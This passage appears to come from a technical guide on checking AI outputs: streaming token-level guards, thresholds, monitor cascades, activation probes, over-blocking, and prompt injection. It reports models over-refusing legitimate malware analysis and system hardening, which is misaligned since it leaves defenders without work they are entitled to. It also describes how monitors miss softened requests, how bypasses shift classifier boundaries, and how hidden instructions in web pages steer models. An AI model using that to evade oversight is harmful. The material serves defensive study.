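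To train such a model, the developers needed a label for every token, not just for every response. In each unsafe training response, they marked the onset, which is the first character of the earliest passage that makes the response unsafe. If a response restates the question, adds a caveat and then gives a forbidden procedure, the onset is where the procedure begins. They labelled tokens before the onset safe and the rest unsafe. During the first phase of training, they weighted errors within 16 tokens of a mid-response onset five times as heavily as other errors, to teach the guard when to raise a flag as well as whether to raise one.

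A rule then turns the scores into a decision. HaloGuard 2.0 flags the response if either of two things happens:

- one token scores at least 0.975
- two tokens in a row score at least 0.70.

Suppose five successive tokens score 0.12, 0.81, 0.40, 0.74 and 0.78. The 0.81 doesn't trigger the rule because it is isolated, but the last two scores together do. A single score of 0.98 would also have triggered it. The high threshold is meant to catch very short harmful answers, and the lower one to catch a response that gradually becomes harmful.

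Lenin and colleagues considered only rules that could flag a harmful response of one to three tokens. A rule that requires a long run of high scores may do well on benchmarks, where unsafe responses are mostly long, but it could never flag a one-word answer. (Their separate multilingual guard does not meet this standard. It needs three high scores in a row, so it can't flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens.)

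The verdict is latched, which means that once the rule has flagged a response, later harmless text can't clear it. Otherwise a model could give a dangerous procedure, add a paragraph on safety and end up with a safe verdict.

### A guard that judged the prompt

The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 scored an average F1 of 72.8 on the six benchmarks in the earlier table, but a different test showed that the guard hardly used the response.

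Lenin and colleagues generated 332 matched pairs of responses for this test. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through while the other stays safe. The guard handles a pair correctly if it flags the harmful response and does not flag the safe one.

The base guard handled 13.9 per cent of the pairs correctly, whereas tossing a coin for each response would get 25 per cent. It flagged both responses in 45.8 per cent of pairs and neither in 40.4 per cent, and it never flagged only the safe one. Lenin and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the guard relied on the prompt, which the two responses share. The timing of its flags also fits this explanation, as its first flag on the harmful responses came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began.

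The guard had learned to recognise a suspicious prompt and flag whatever followed. It could do well this way in training because 97.8 per cent of the 144,721 unsafe responses in the first training set were harmful from their first token. In use, such a guard would cut off refusals and careful educational answers to alarming questions.

Lenin and colleagues' first attempts to correct this went badly. They relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe, which halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. They then trained on matched pairs, with the safe responses written by one model and the unsafe ones by another. The share of test pairs handled correctly rose from 13.9 to 88 per cent, but average F1 on the benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The guard had probably learned partly to distinguish the two models' writing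 styles.

The final corrective set contains 106,043 responses. Every safe response has an unsafe counterpart of similar wording and length, written by the same model for the same prompt. About half of the unsafe responses begin with harmless text, such as a caveat or even a refusal, before turning harmful. The developers generated the harmless and harmful parts separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful text began.

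They fine-tuned a copy of the base guard on this set. In an earlier round, a copy corrected this way had scored 69.1 on the benchmarks, worse than the base guard. It relied less on the prompt shortcut, but its scores had bunched together, so no single threshold separated safe from unsafe responses as well as before.

The remedy was to average the base guard and the corrected copy, parameter by parameter, to produce the released guard. This raised average F1 from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false positives across the six benchmarks from 1,465 to 912.

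Averaging also undid some of the correction. In a comparison from the earlier round, the equal average had a higher F1 than the corrected model alone (81.0 against 76.3) but a much lower onset recall (47.6 per cent against 72.6 per cent). A deployer who cares most about harm that starts late in a response might reasonably prefer a model closer to the corrected one.

The average of 83.6 is probably a little high, because Lenin and colleagues built the corrective data partly from the guard's mistakes on these benchmarks. They kept the benchmark responses out of the training data, but the training still targeted the kinds of case that the benchmarks contain. They also chose the two thresholds on the benchmarks themselves. This made little difference, since the average was still 83.3 when they chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other.

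The released guard also still misses 30.1 per cent of harmful responses on WildGuardTest, slightly more than the base guard's 28.7 per cent. The gain on that test came entirely from a drop in false positives, from 14.1 to 4.9 per cent of safe responses.

### The cost of scoring every token

Lenin and colleagues report that one H100, a data-centre graphics chip, averages 0.37 milliseconds per token when it checks 64 responses at once. This figure measures the chip's total throughput, not how long a user waits, because each step takes 23.7 milliseconds and scores one token from each response. With only one response to check, a step still takes 22.2 milliseconds.

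In the worked example, a new token arrives every 20 milliseconds. If the guard scored strictly one token per step with 64 responses in progress, it would fall another 3.7 milliseconds behind with each token. It would score token 300 about 1.1 seconds late, when the model had already written another 55 tokens. If the system held text until the guard passed it, the user would see the text late by the same amount.

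This problem looks solvable, because a guard of this kind can process two waiting tokens in one pass, and Lenin and colleagues expect a standard software optimisation, which they had not applied, to substantially cut the time for a single response. Still, a deployer should compare the guard's time per step with its own model's speed rather than rely on the cost per token.

The guard is also limited by length, because its developers trained it on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, it scores one window at the start and another at the end, which together cover roughly twice that length. This stops an attacker from hiding a harmful passage behind a long harmless introduction, but the middle of a very long answer could still go unscored.

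### Finding the onset, or predicting it

Most safety datasets label whole responses, and people often disagree about which token makes a response harmful. Developers of streaming guards have therefore looked for ways to find automatically where the harmful content begins.

To train Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Alibaba's guard, the developers identified the token at which each unsafe training response became unsafe. They cut the response off after every token and had several language models write continuations from each cut. If the full-response guard judged at least 85 per cent of the completed texts unsafe or controversial, that cut became a candidate for the onset. This method alone tends to place the onset too early, because some models will turn a harmless opening into something harmful. A large language model therefore also judged the prefix without considering what might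 follow. The onset was the first token at which both tests gave an unsafe verdict.

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from labels on whole responses, but gradually refines the token-level targets during training. The guard checks each token before release and has only 16 million trainable parameters.

Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. It scores about two points lower on average than the full-response version, a small loss in exchange for flagging responses early. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also tests its timing on 813 unsafe responses in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in nearly 86 per cent of them. The task was harder when the response included the model's reasoning, which is long and informal. The guard detected unsafe content within the first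 128 tokens in about two-thirds of 569 such cases.

Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 responses and found that the marked sentence is the first one in 91 per cent of them. A program that flagged the opening words of every response would therefore do better on this measure than Qwen3Guard-Stream, which scored 86 per cent. The test mostly measures whether a guard notices harm at the start of a response, and it provides little evidence about how well a guard handles responses that turn harmful later.

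Kavumba and colleagues also question whether a guard should wait for the onset of harmful content. Their guard, StreamGuard, predicts how harmful the rest of the response is likely to be. After "To build a bomb, first you must", an onset detector may still classify the response as safe because the text contains no instructions yet. StreamGuard should give it a high score because most of the likely continuations are harmful.

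To produce the training targets, four language models each wrote four continuations of a prefix, and a full-response guard scored all 16 completed texts between 0 and 1. The target was the average score:

target = (score 1 + score 2 + … + score 16) ÷ 16

If 12 continuations scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target if most continuations are harmless, even when the original response was harmful. The developers don't need to find exactly where the harm begins, and they can reuse the targets for models that divide text into tokens differently.

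The 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6 per cent of the 813 responses by the end of the marked sentence and missed 4.9 per cent altogether. Qwen3Guard-Stream, at the same size, flagged 89.9 per cent by that point and missed 7.9 per cent. Every response in this set is unsafe and an early flag counts as on time, so a program that flagged everything immediately would score 100 per cent.

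Kavumba and colleagues therefore also tested the guards on the safe responses in XSTest-Response, the benchmark of prompts that only sound dangerous. StreamGuard flagged 4.5 per cent of these and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6 per cent, so StreamGuard's better timing did not come from flagging more responses in general. On the six benchmarks, StreamGuard averaged 81.9, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size and 83.6 for the much smaller HaloGuard 2.0.

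StreamGuard's score depends on what the four models would write next, but the deployed model may behave differently. If it is more careful than they are, StreamGuard could stop answers that were about to become refusals or warnings. When Kavumba and colleagues used the worst of the 16 scores as the target instead of the average, timely flags rose to 95.1 per cent, but false positives on XSTest-Response also rose, to 6.8 per cent.

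### Releasing one sentence at a time

Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable verdict, so their guard, SentGuard, checks the response at each sentence boundary. A small buffer collects tokens until punctuation ends the sentence. The guard then checks the response so far while the model writes the next sentence, and the user sees only sentences that have passed.

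The check adds little delay because the model keeps generating text while the guard works. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying responses that averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces, with 36 milliseconds per check. If the model had to pause for every check, the checks would add 576 milliseconds in total. With overlap, only the final check adds time, so the total is 36 milliseconds at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model finishes some sentences before the guard has checked the previous one, and the total rises to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures come from a simulation, not a live service with many users, and they don't include the wait for the first sentence.

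Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard partly on incomplete responses, with extra examples from around the first unsafe sentence. On WildGuardTest, the final version caught 88.7 per cent of harmful responses within two sentences, compared with 61.3 per cent for a version trained only on complete responses.

Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5 per cent of unsafe responses within two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.41 per cent of safe responses at some point, though 15.2 per cent on SafeRLHF. The two sentences are counted from the beginning of the response, not from where the unsafe content begins. A guard that judged only the prompt could therefore do well on this measure, as it could on the timing test for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The matched-pair test would show whether SentGuard and StreamGuard use the same shortcut as the first HaloGuard 2.0.

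Stopping early also saves computation. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard classified a harmful response from the first 4.7 per cent of its text on average, which avoided generating about 450 more tokens.

### What products give up for speed

Most commercial services hold text back to check it by default and offer a faster mode that doesn't. The default can be annoying to use. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for developers, covers text arriving slowly and "in big chunks" from Microsoft's service. It lists a fix that some users had reported, switching to Microsoft's asynchronous filter, which checks text after it is sent.

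Microsoft (2023) first offered this mode only to trusted customers who applied for it, but it is now open to all customers. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the service sends each token immediately and guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violating text. At four characters per token, that is about 250 tokens, or five seconds of output in the worked example. The service could therefore meet its guarantee even if the user saw most of the harmful half of the answer.

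Microsoft makes the deployer's application responsible for removing text that has already appeared. The service reports how much of the text it has checked and which characters each result covers. In one of Microsoft's samples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the words stream out one by one until the filter detects protected material in a span of 991 characters and ends the response. Microsoft warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment may not cover material flagged late in this way, so the deployer may also lose some legal protection by using the faster mode.

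AWS warns that Amazon's faster mode doesn't support masking of sensitive information. The default mode can replace a customer's telephone number with a placeholder before anyone sees it, but in the faster mode the number would already be on the screen.

NVIDIA's software checks the complete response unless the deployer turns streaming on. With streaming on, it checks the response in chunks, and NVIDIA recommends a chunk size of 128 to 256 tokens. Smaller chunks reduce the delay, but the check may miss a violation that is spread over several of them. To reduce this risk, the software checks each chunk together with the text just before it, 50 tokens by default. This doesn't help if the parts of the violation are further apart.

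A separate setting, which is on in NVIDIA's sample configuration, sends tokens to the user before the check runs. If the check then finds a violation, the software sends an error message, and the deployer's application has to handle the text already on the screen. With this setting on, users can see unsafe content, even though NVIDIA claims that checking each chunk ensures that partial outputs don't expose it.

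Removing text from a screen works better for some users than for others. At 50 tokens a second, the model writes roughly nine times as fast as most people read. In the worked example, an ordinary reader would need nearly a minute to reach token 300, and would probably never see the harmful part if the application deleted it within a few seconds. But if the harm is in the first sentence, as in most of the test responses above, the reader sees it at once.

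Deleting harmful text after it has been streamed does not stop a user who wants it, because they can record the screen or save the stream as it arrives. Deletion also cannot take back words that a voice assistant has spoken or undo a command that another program has run.

For the most severe categories of harm, Lenin and colleagues advise deployers to hold back a short buffer of text even when the guard scores every token. In the worked example, a 50-token buffer would delay the text by one second and hide all of the harmful text if the guard flagged it within 50 tokens of its start.

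## Setting thresholds and combining checks

Even if a check does well in testing, most of its flags on a live service can be wrong, because harmful responses are rare there. Suppose a service produces 10 million responses, of which 1,000 are harmful. A check with 90 per cent recall flags 900 of the harmful ones. If its false positive rate is 0.5 per cent, it also flags 49,995 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones. The check is then right in 900 of its 50,895 flags, a precision of 1.8 per cent.

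The check in the earlier example of 100 responses had a false positive rate twenty times as high, but its precision was 47 per cent because one response in ten broke the policy. To reach 50 per cent precision here without losing recall, the new check could flag only 900 harmless responses, a false positive rate of 0.009 per cent. This would be hard to achieve with a single check.

A second check can remove most of the false positives. Suppose it examines only the flagged responses, with 95 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 2 per cent. It confirms 855 of the 900 harmful responses and about 1,000 of the 49,995 harmless ones, so precision rises to 46 per cent. It also misses 45 harmful responses that the first check caught, which lowers overall recall to 85.5 per cent.

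The deployer could also run both checks on every response and act if either flags it. This catches more of the harmful responses but also acts on the false positives of both checks.

| Rule | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 900 | 49,995 | 1.8% |
| Second check alone | 950 | 199,980 | 0.5% |
| Flag if either check does | 995 | 248,975 | 0.4% |
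| Flag only if both do | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |

### When two checks make the same mistake

The last two rows assume that the checks err independently, meaning that the second is no more likely to misjudge a response that the first misjudged. In practice, a toxicology lecture that triggers one guard model will often trigger another. Suppose the second check still flags 2 per cent of harmless responses overall, but 20 per cent of those that the first check wrongly flagged. Both checks then wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless responses, and precision drops from 46 to 8 per cent. A deployer should therefore measure the second check on responses that the first has flagged, because its error rate on ordinary traffic can be badly misleading.

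Shared misses do more damage under the either-flag rule. If the checks miss harmful responses independently, only 5 of the 1,000 get past both, but 50 do if the first check also misses every harmful response that the second misses.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested how often real checks miss the same requests. The study used 647 harmful requests, each in three versions that differed only in how openly they stated their aim. For 344 of these requests, Google's Gemma-4-31B refused the bluntest version but answered a softer one. Karne ran seven monitors on these requests, four text guards and three based on the model's internal states, each set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary prompts. The best monitor missed 153 of the 344 and the worst missed 321.

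Combining monitors helped very little. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The best pair missed 108 requests instead of 153, but it also flagged 1.8 per cent of ordinary prompts. When Karne allowed the best single monitor to flag the same share, it missed only 116. When Karne limited the total share of ordinary prompts flagged to 1 per cent, no pair under the either-flag rule beat the best single monitor, and all seven monitors together missed 184 requests.

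All the monitors gave lower scores to softer wording, and the model's own safety training had the same weakness. Every monitor was 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request the model refused as one it answered. Recall on a standard set of harmful prompts can therefore overstate what a guard adds to a trained model, because the model would have refused many of the caught requests anyway. These monitors judged only the request. A check on the response may do better, because a harmful answer can be explicit even when the question was not.

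### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a lower threshold would raise the first check's recall from 90 to 95 per cent and its false positive rate from 0.5 to 2 per cent. The check would then catch 50 more harmful responses and flag 149,985 more harmless ones, or about 3,000 for each extra harmful response caught. The change is worthwhile only if a missed violation does more than 3,000 times as much harm as a false flag. That could easily be true of help with a chemical weapon, but it is very unlikely to be true of a mild swear word.

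The same reasoning gives a rule for a single response. If *p* is the probability that the response is harmful, *M* is the cost of a miss and *F* is the cost of a false flag, the deployer should flag the response when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

When *M* is 3,000 times *F*, the threshold is a probability of about 0.03 per cent. It is this low because, at that ratio, one catch is worth 3,000 false flags.

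A guard model's score is rarely a true probability. Suppose a guard was trained on data that was half harmful, and its scores were accurate probabilities on that data. A score of 0.99 on that data means the odds are 99 to 1 that the response is harmful. On a service where one response in 10,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of about 1 to 100, or a 1 per cent chance.

For this reason, developers usually set thresholds from error rates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for a check on requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of the false positive rate and the share of attacks missed, with the heaviest weight on false positives from unrelated, harmless traffic. In the example of 10 million responses, one percentage point of false positives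 is 99,990 responses, while one percentage point of misses is ten, so this weighting doesn't imply that they considered one false flag worse than one missed attack.

To calibrate a check on ordinary traffic, the deployer scores responses that reviewers have confirmed as harmless and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share exceeds it. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies a formal version of this method, conformal prediction, to phishing emails. With 999 harmless examples and a target of 1 per cent, the threshold would be the 990th-lowest score. If a new harmless item comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to fall at any position among the others, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 1 per cent. The guarantee covers only the overall rate of false flags, and doesn't set a minimum for recall or ensure that the false-flag rate is equal across groups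 of users.

The method fails if the traffic changes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested text-similarity checks on AI agents with a threshold that raised no flags on 192 legitimate calibration tasks. On 192 new legitimate tasks with different templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.8 per cent of one model's replies and 35.9 per cent of another's. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, since zero flags in 192 tasks would normally indicate a true rate below about 1.6 per cent. Using this stricter threshold had also cut the real failures detected for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1.

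Checking whether a system meets a very low target for false positives also requires a large sample. If a check flags 5 of 10,000 harmless responses, its estimated false positive rate is 0.05 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be less than half or more than double that.

Moving a guard's threshold between 0 and 1 changes hardly any verdicts if nearly all its scores lie close to those extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a guard whose scoring method allows intermediate scores. A different threshold also can't fix scores that rank responses badly. When Karne allowed the text guards to flag 10 per cent of ordinary prompts, they still missed on average more than a third of the 344 requests.

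### Parallel checks and cascades

Checks that run in parallel delay the response only as long as the slowest one takes, but the deployer pays for all of them on every response. In a cascade, a cheap check screens every response and an expensive one examines only the suspicious cases. If the cheap check costs *a* per response, the expensive one costs *b*, and a share *e* of responses goes on to the expensive one, the average cost per response is *a* + *eb*.

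Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage because a flag there leads to a closer check instead of a refusal. Misses must be rare, since the second stage checks only what the first one flags. The first stage's threshold should therefore be much lower than it would be if that check were used alone.

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds for the first stage. Their system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either stage alone, though the margins of error were wide. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The cascade tested earlier in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) matched the best single monitor at a fraction of the cost but did not surpass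 it.

In both systems, the stage that uses less compute is an activation probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. The simplest type, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model requires about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter guard requires about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

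A probe ties the check to one model, because another model's activations have different meanings. The deployer also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted service don't have. A probe can also fail on text unlike its training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text dilutes a short harmful passage. They got better results by using the highest score from any single token or short window of tokens.

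### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that protect against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on synthetic examples generated from a constitution, a written list of what is and is not allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original 2025 system increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

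Cunningham and colleagues published a cascaded version in January 2026. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the prompt and response together, and the system combines the scores from the probe and the classifier.

The probe's raw score can jump sharply because of a single word, so the developers smooth it. In training, they average it over 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens score −2 and one scores +8, on a scale where zero means a 50 per cent chance of harm. The +8 token alone would indicate near-certain harm, but the average is about −1.4, or a 20 per cent chance. Sixteen tokens that each score +2 would give 88 per cent. In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one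 number. With smoothing, a very short harmful passage may not raise the average enough. Token-level stopping rules like HaloGuard 2.0's are designed to avoid this problem.

The training labels also cause a problem because they apply to whole exchanges. Two responses can share a harmless opening before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards scoring that opening at 50 per cent, since it appears in one harmful and one harmless example. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error by how harmful the probe currently rates it. A low score on the opening then adds almost nothing to the total error, even when the response later turns harmful, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

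For an escalated exchange, the final score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This example uses a threshold of zero for simplicity. If the probe gives +1 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.8, so the system does not flag the exchange even though the probe's score is mildly suspicious. If the probe gives +6 and the classifier still gives −3, the final score is +1.95 and the system flags the exchange.

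Combining the scores helps only if the two checks make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. Karne's less encouraging result came from general-purpose monitors, whereas Anthropic trained both of its checks for one narrow subject. The Anthropic result may slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

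Anthropic ran the complete system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent. At those rates, about 550,000 of 10 million exchanges would go to the second stage and 5,000 would be flagged. If 1,000 of these exchanges were harmful, as in the earlier example, precision could not exceed 20 per cent even if the system caught them all. The flag rate also doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

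Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

| System | Computing cost relative to previous system | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous system (separate prompt and response classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's claim of an 87 per cent drop in refusals uses the previous system's rate of 0.38 per cent, from the original paper, as its baseline. A different measurement put that system's rate at 0.073 per cent, which makes the drop only about a third. The two intermediate designs also refused less than the final one, so the strongest argument for the final design is its low cost.

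Most of the saving in compute comes from the first stage. In the cascade of two separate classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and sent on about 10 per cent of traffic. If the first uses one unit per exchange, the average is 1 + (0.10 × 3) = 1.3 units, and the first stage accounts for 77 per cent of it. If the first stage is instead a probe that uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5 per cent of traffic, the average is about 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units, an eightfold reduction that matches the reported one. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1 per cent of the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

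Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, but none of their methods got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

Newer probes keep a memory of the conversation instead of averaging recent scores. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe one from Reflection AI with about 350,000 parameters. They labelled separate passages within each conversation, so that the score can rise at a harmful request and fall again when the model refuses. With both set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, and a general language model that checked the text caught 72.7 per cent. The 5 per cent limit isn't comparable with Anthropic's flag rate, which is a hundredth as high, because the harmless conversations in this test were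 deliberately difficult. The probe reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6 per cent, but it ran on an additional graphics chip, which adds to the cost.

### The biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose to over-block biology queries when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It blocked almost all of them, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). When a classifier raises a flag, a less capable model answers instead.

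Anthropic sets the boundary so that the classifier also flags requests that are very likely harmless, which it calls a safety margin. One argument for the margin is that misuse of an advanced model in biology could be catastrophic. Another is that legitimate and malicious users are hard to tell apart. Vaccine researchers may need to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and a weapons developer can describe the same work in the same words. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

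A wide margin is easier to defend with the fallback than with outright refusals. If a wrongly flagged user still gets a decent answer from another model, *F* in the threshold rule above is smaller, which justifies a lower threshold. The loss is slight for a student asking about cell division, but much larger for a researcher who needs what only the stronger model can do.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a revised classifier that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Moving the threshold alone would have let more harmful requests through, but a better classifier can reduce false positives without doing so. Anthropic says the new version still generally flags harmful and dual-use requests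 (those that could serve good or harmful ends), but it gave no recall figures for either version. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85 per cent came from greater accuracy and how much from a narrower margin.

In August, the figure covered all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Either way, the main beneficiaries were clinicians and people asking about symptoms, lab results and coursework.

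Professional research in some fields is still often blocked. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers versions up to Fable 5.2, lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the subjects where a large fraction of requests still go to another model. Many of the scientists affected have innocent purposes, but by Anthropic's definition most of these blocks are not errors, because the policy covers dual-use work regardless of who asks for it. A more accurate classifier would enforce that policy more consistently, so it would not help these scientists, who need a different policy or a way to prove who they are.

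There is some evidence that the danger is real. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. These cases suggest that trained researchers bring worrying work to these models, which supports caution about professional requests in particular. They don't show how wide the margin should be, because that depends on how many such users a narrower margin would have missed.

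### Security responders and the safety margin

The sharpest complaints about over-blocking come from cybersecurity. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, Bianco (2026) explains that when a model refuses to unscramble malicious code or explain a working exploit, the defender has to do the work by hand, and during a live attack the lost time helps the attacker. Bianco argues that attackers don't have this problem, because they can run openly available models with far fewer restrictions.

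Bianco's main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that commercial providers' guardrails blocked its first attempts to analyse the attack, because the logs contained real attack commands. The company switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Bianco writes that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't report a delay, and says AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. It also says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It did not name the providers, so the blocks can't be attributed to any particular company's classifier.

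Other evidence suggests that the problem is common. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 examples from a national student competition in cyber defence. Models refused defensive requests that contained security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 34.3 per cent of malware-analysis requests and 43.8 per cent of system-hardening requests. Telling the model that the user was authorised to do the work increased refusals. The models themselves refused, so loosening an outside check would not have helped. According to SC Media, Krell, of Suzu Labs, still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models more often block legitimate analysis.

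Anthropic's policy supports part of the complaint. Its description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block. When they do block such work, it is probably a false positive from the safety margin. The checks also cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a defender who uploads an attacker's commands may be flagged even if the question is innocent.

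The margin is justified partly because classifiers are imperfect. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that many bypasses shift the boundary only slightly. If the boundary is set so that it also blocks many harmless requests, a small shift lets more of those through, whereas with no margin it would let harmful ones through. After Amazon researchers reported a bypass in June, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

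Bianco's argument about unrestricted models is strongest for tasks those models can already do. Blocking log analysis on Fable 5 hardly hinders an attacker who can run GLM-5.2, but does hinder a defender who depends on a hosted service. The argument is much weaker for abilities that no open model has, such as finding flaws that otherwise only top experts could find, because an attacker can't easily get them elsewhere. A wide margin is therefore easier to justify around those abilities than around cybersecurity as a whole.

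Anthropic has since moved some way in this direction. With Fable 5.1, it began allowing searches for software vulnerabilities while still redirecting requests to build exploits. It told users of its coding tool to expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that reduction came from the change in policy, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

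For work that remains blocked, Anthropic checks the user as well as the request. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes verification programmes that let vetted security teams and life scientists use the company's most capable models with fewer restrictions. An organisation that first applies during an attack may get access too late. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model they can run on their own machines, and to have it ready before an incident.

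## Checking generated code, links and data for security flaws

The checks described so far look for content that could harm the reader. A response can also cause harm through a program that processes it. A browser may run a script in the response, a database may execute a query, or a developer may install a package the model recommended. A guard model could reasonably pass all three responses, since none of them has to contain hateful or violent content or dangerous information.

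### Output as untrusted input

Security engineers treat data as untrusted if an outsider could have influenced it, as with text typed into a web form. Model output is also untrusted, because it depends on a prompt that often includes other people's text. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, most of what the model reads comes from that page, and whoever wrote it may have hidden instructions in it. Hiding instructions this way is a form of prompt injection.

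OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the resulting weakness as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling" of a model's outputs before they go to other components. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose lists of risks many auditors use as a baseline.

The weakness lies in how a program uses the output, whether or not the output is correct. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI testing tools, notes that OWASP puts wrong answers in a separate category, misinformation. Suppose a programming tutor answers a question about JavaScript with a short, accurate script. If the web page inserts that answer unprocessed, the student's browser may run the script instead of displaying it, even though nobody attacked the system.

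OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the top ten security risks for LLM applications in August. Improper output handling, fifth in the previous edition, is now last, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP. The fall is weak evidence that the problem has shrunk, because the list ranks risks against each other and three-quarters of the score comes from practitioners' votes. The other quarter comes from 6,639 classified real incidents.

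*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, says improper output handling fell in the ranking because other risks became more urgent. It adds that the entry is now broader and includes programs that automatically fetch images and other resources named in a response. According to Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026), OWASP's diagram of the ten risks places improper output handling among the amplifiers. These risks seldom start an attack, but they can turn a manipulated answer into stolen data or a dangerous action.

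OWASP's examples cover several destinations, each with its own defence:

| Where the output goes | What can go wrong | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | A script runs with the user's access to the site | Escape the text for HTML |
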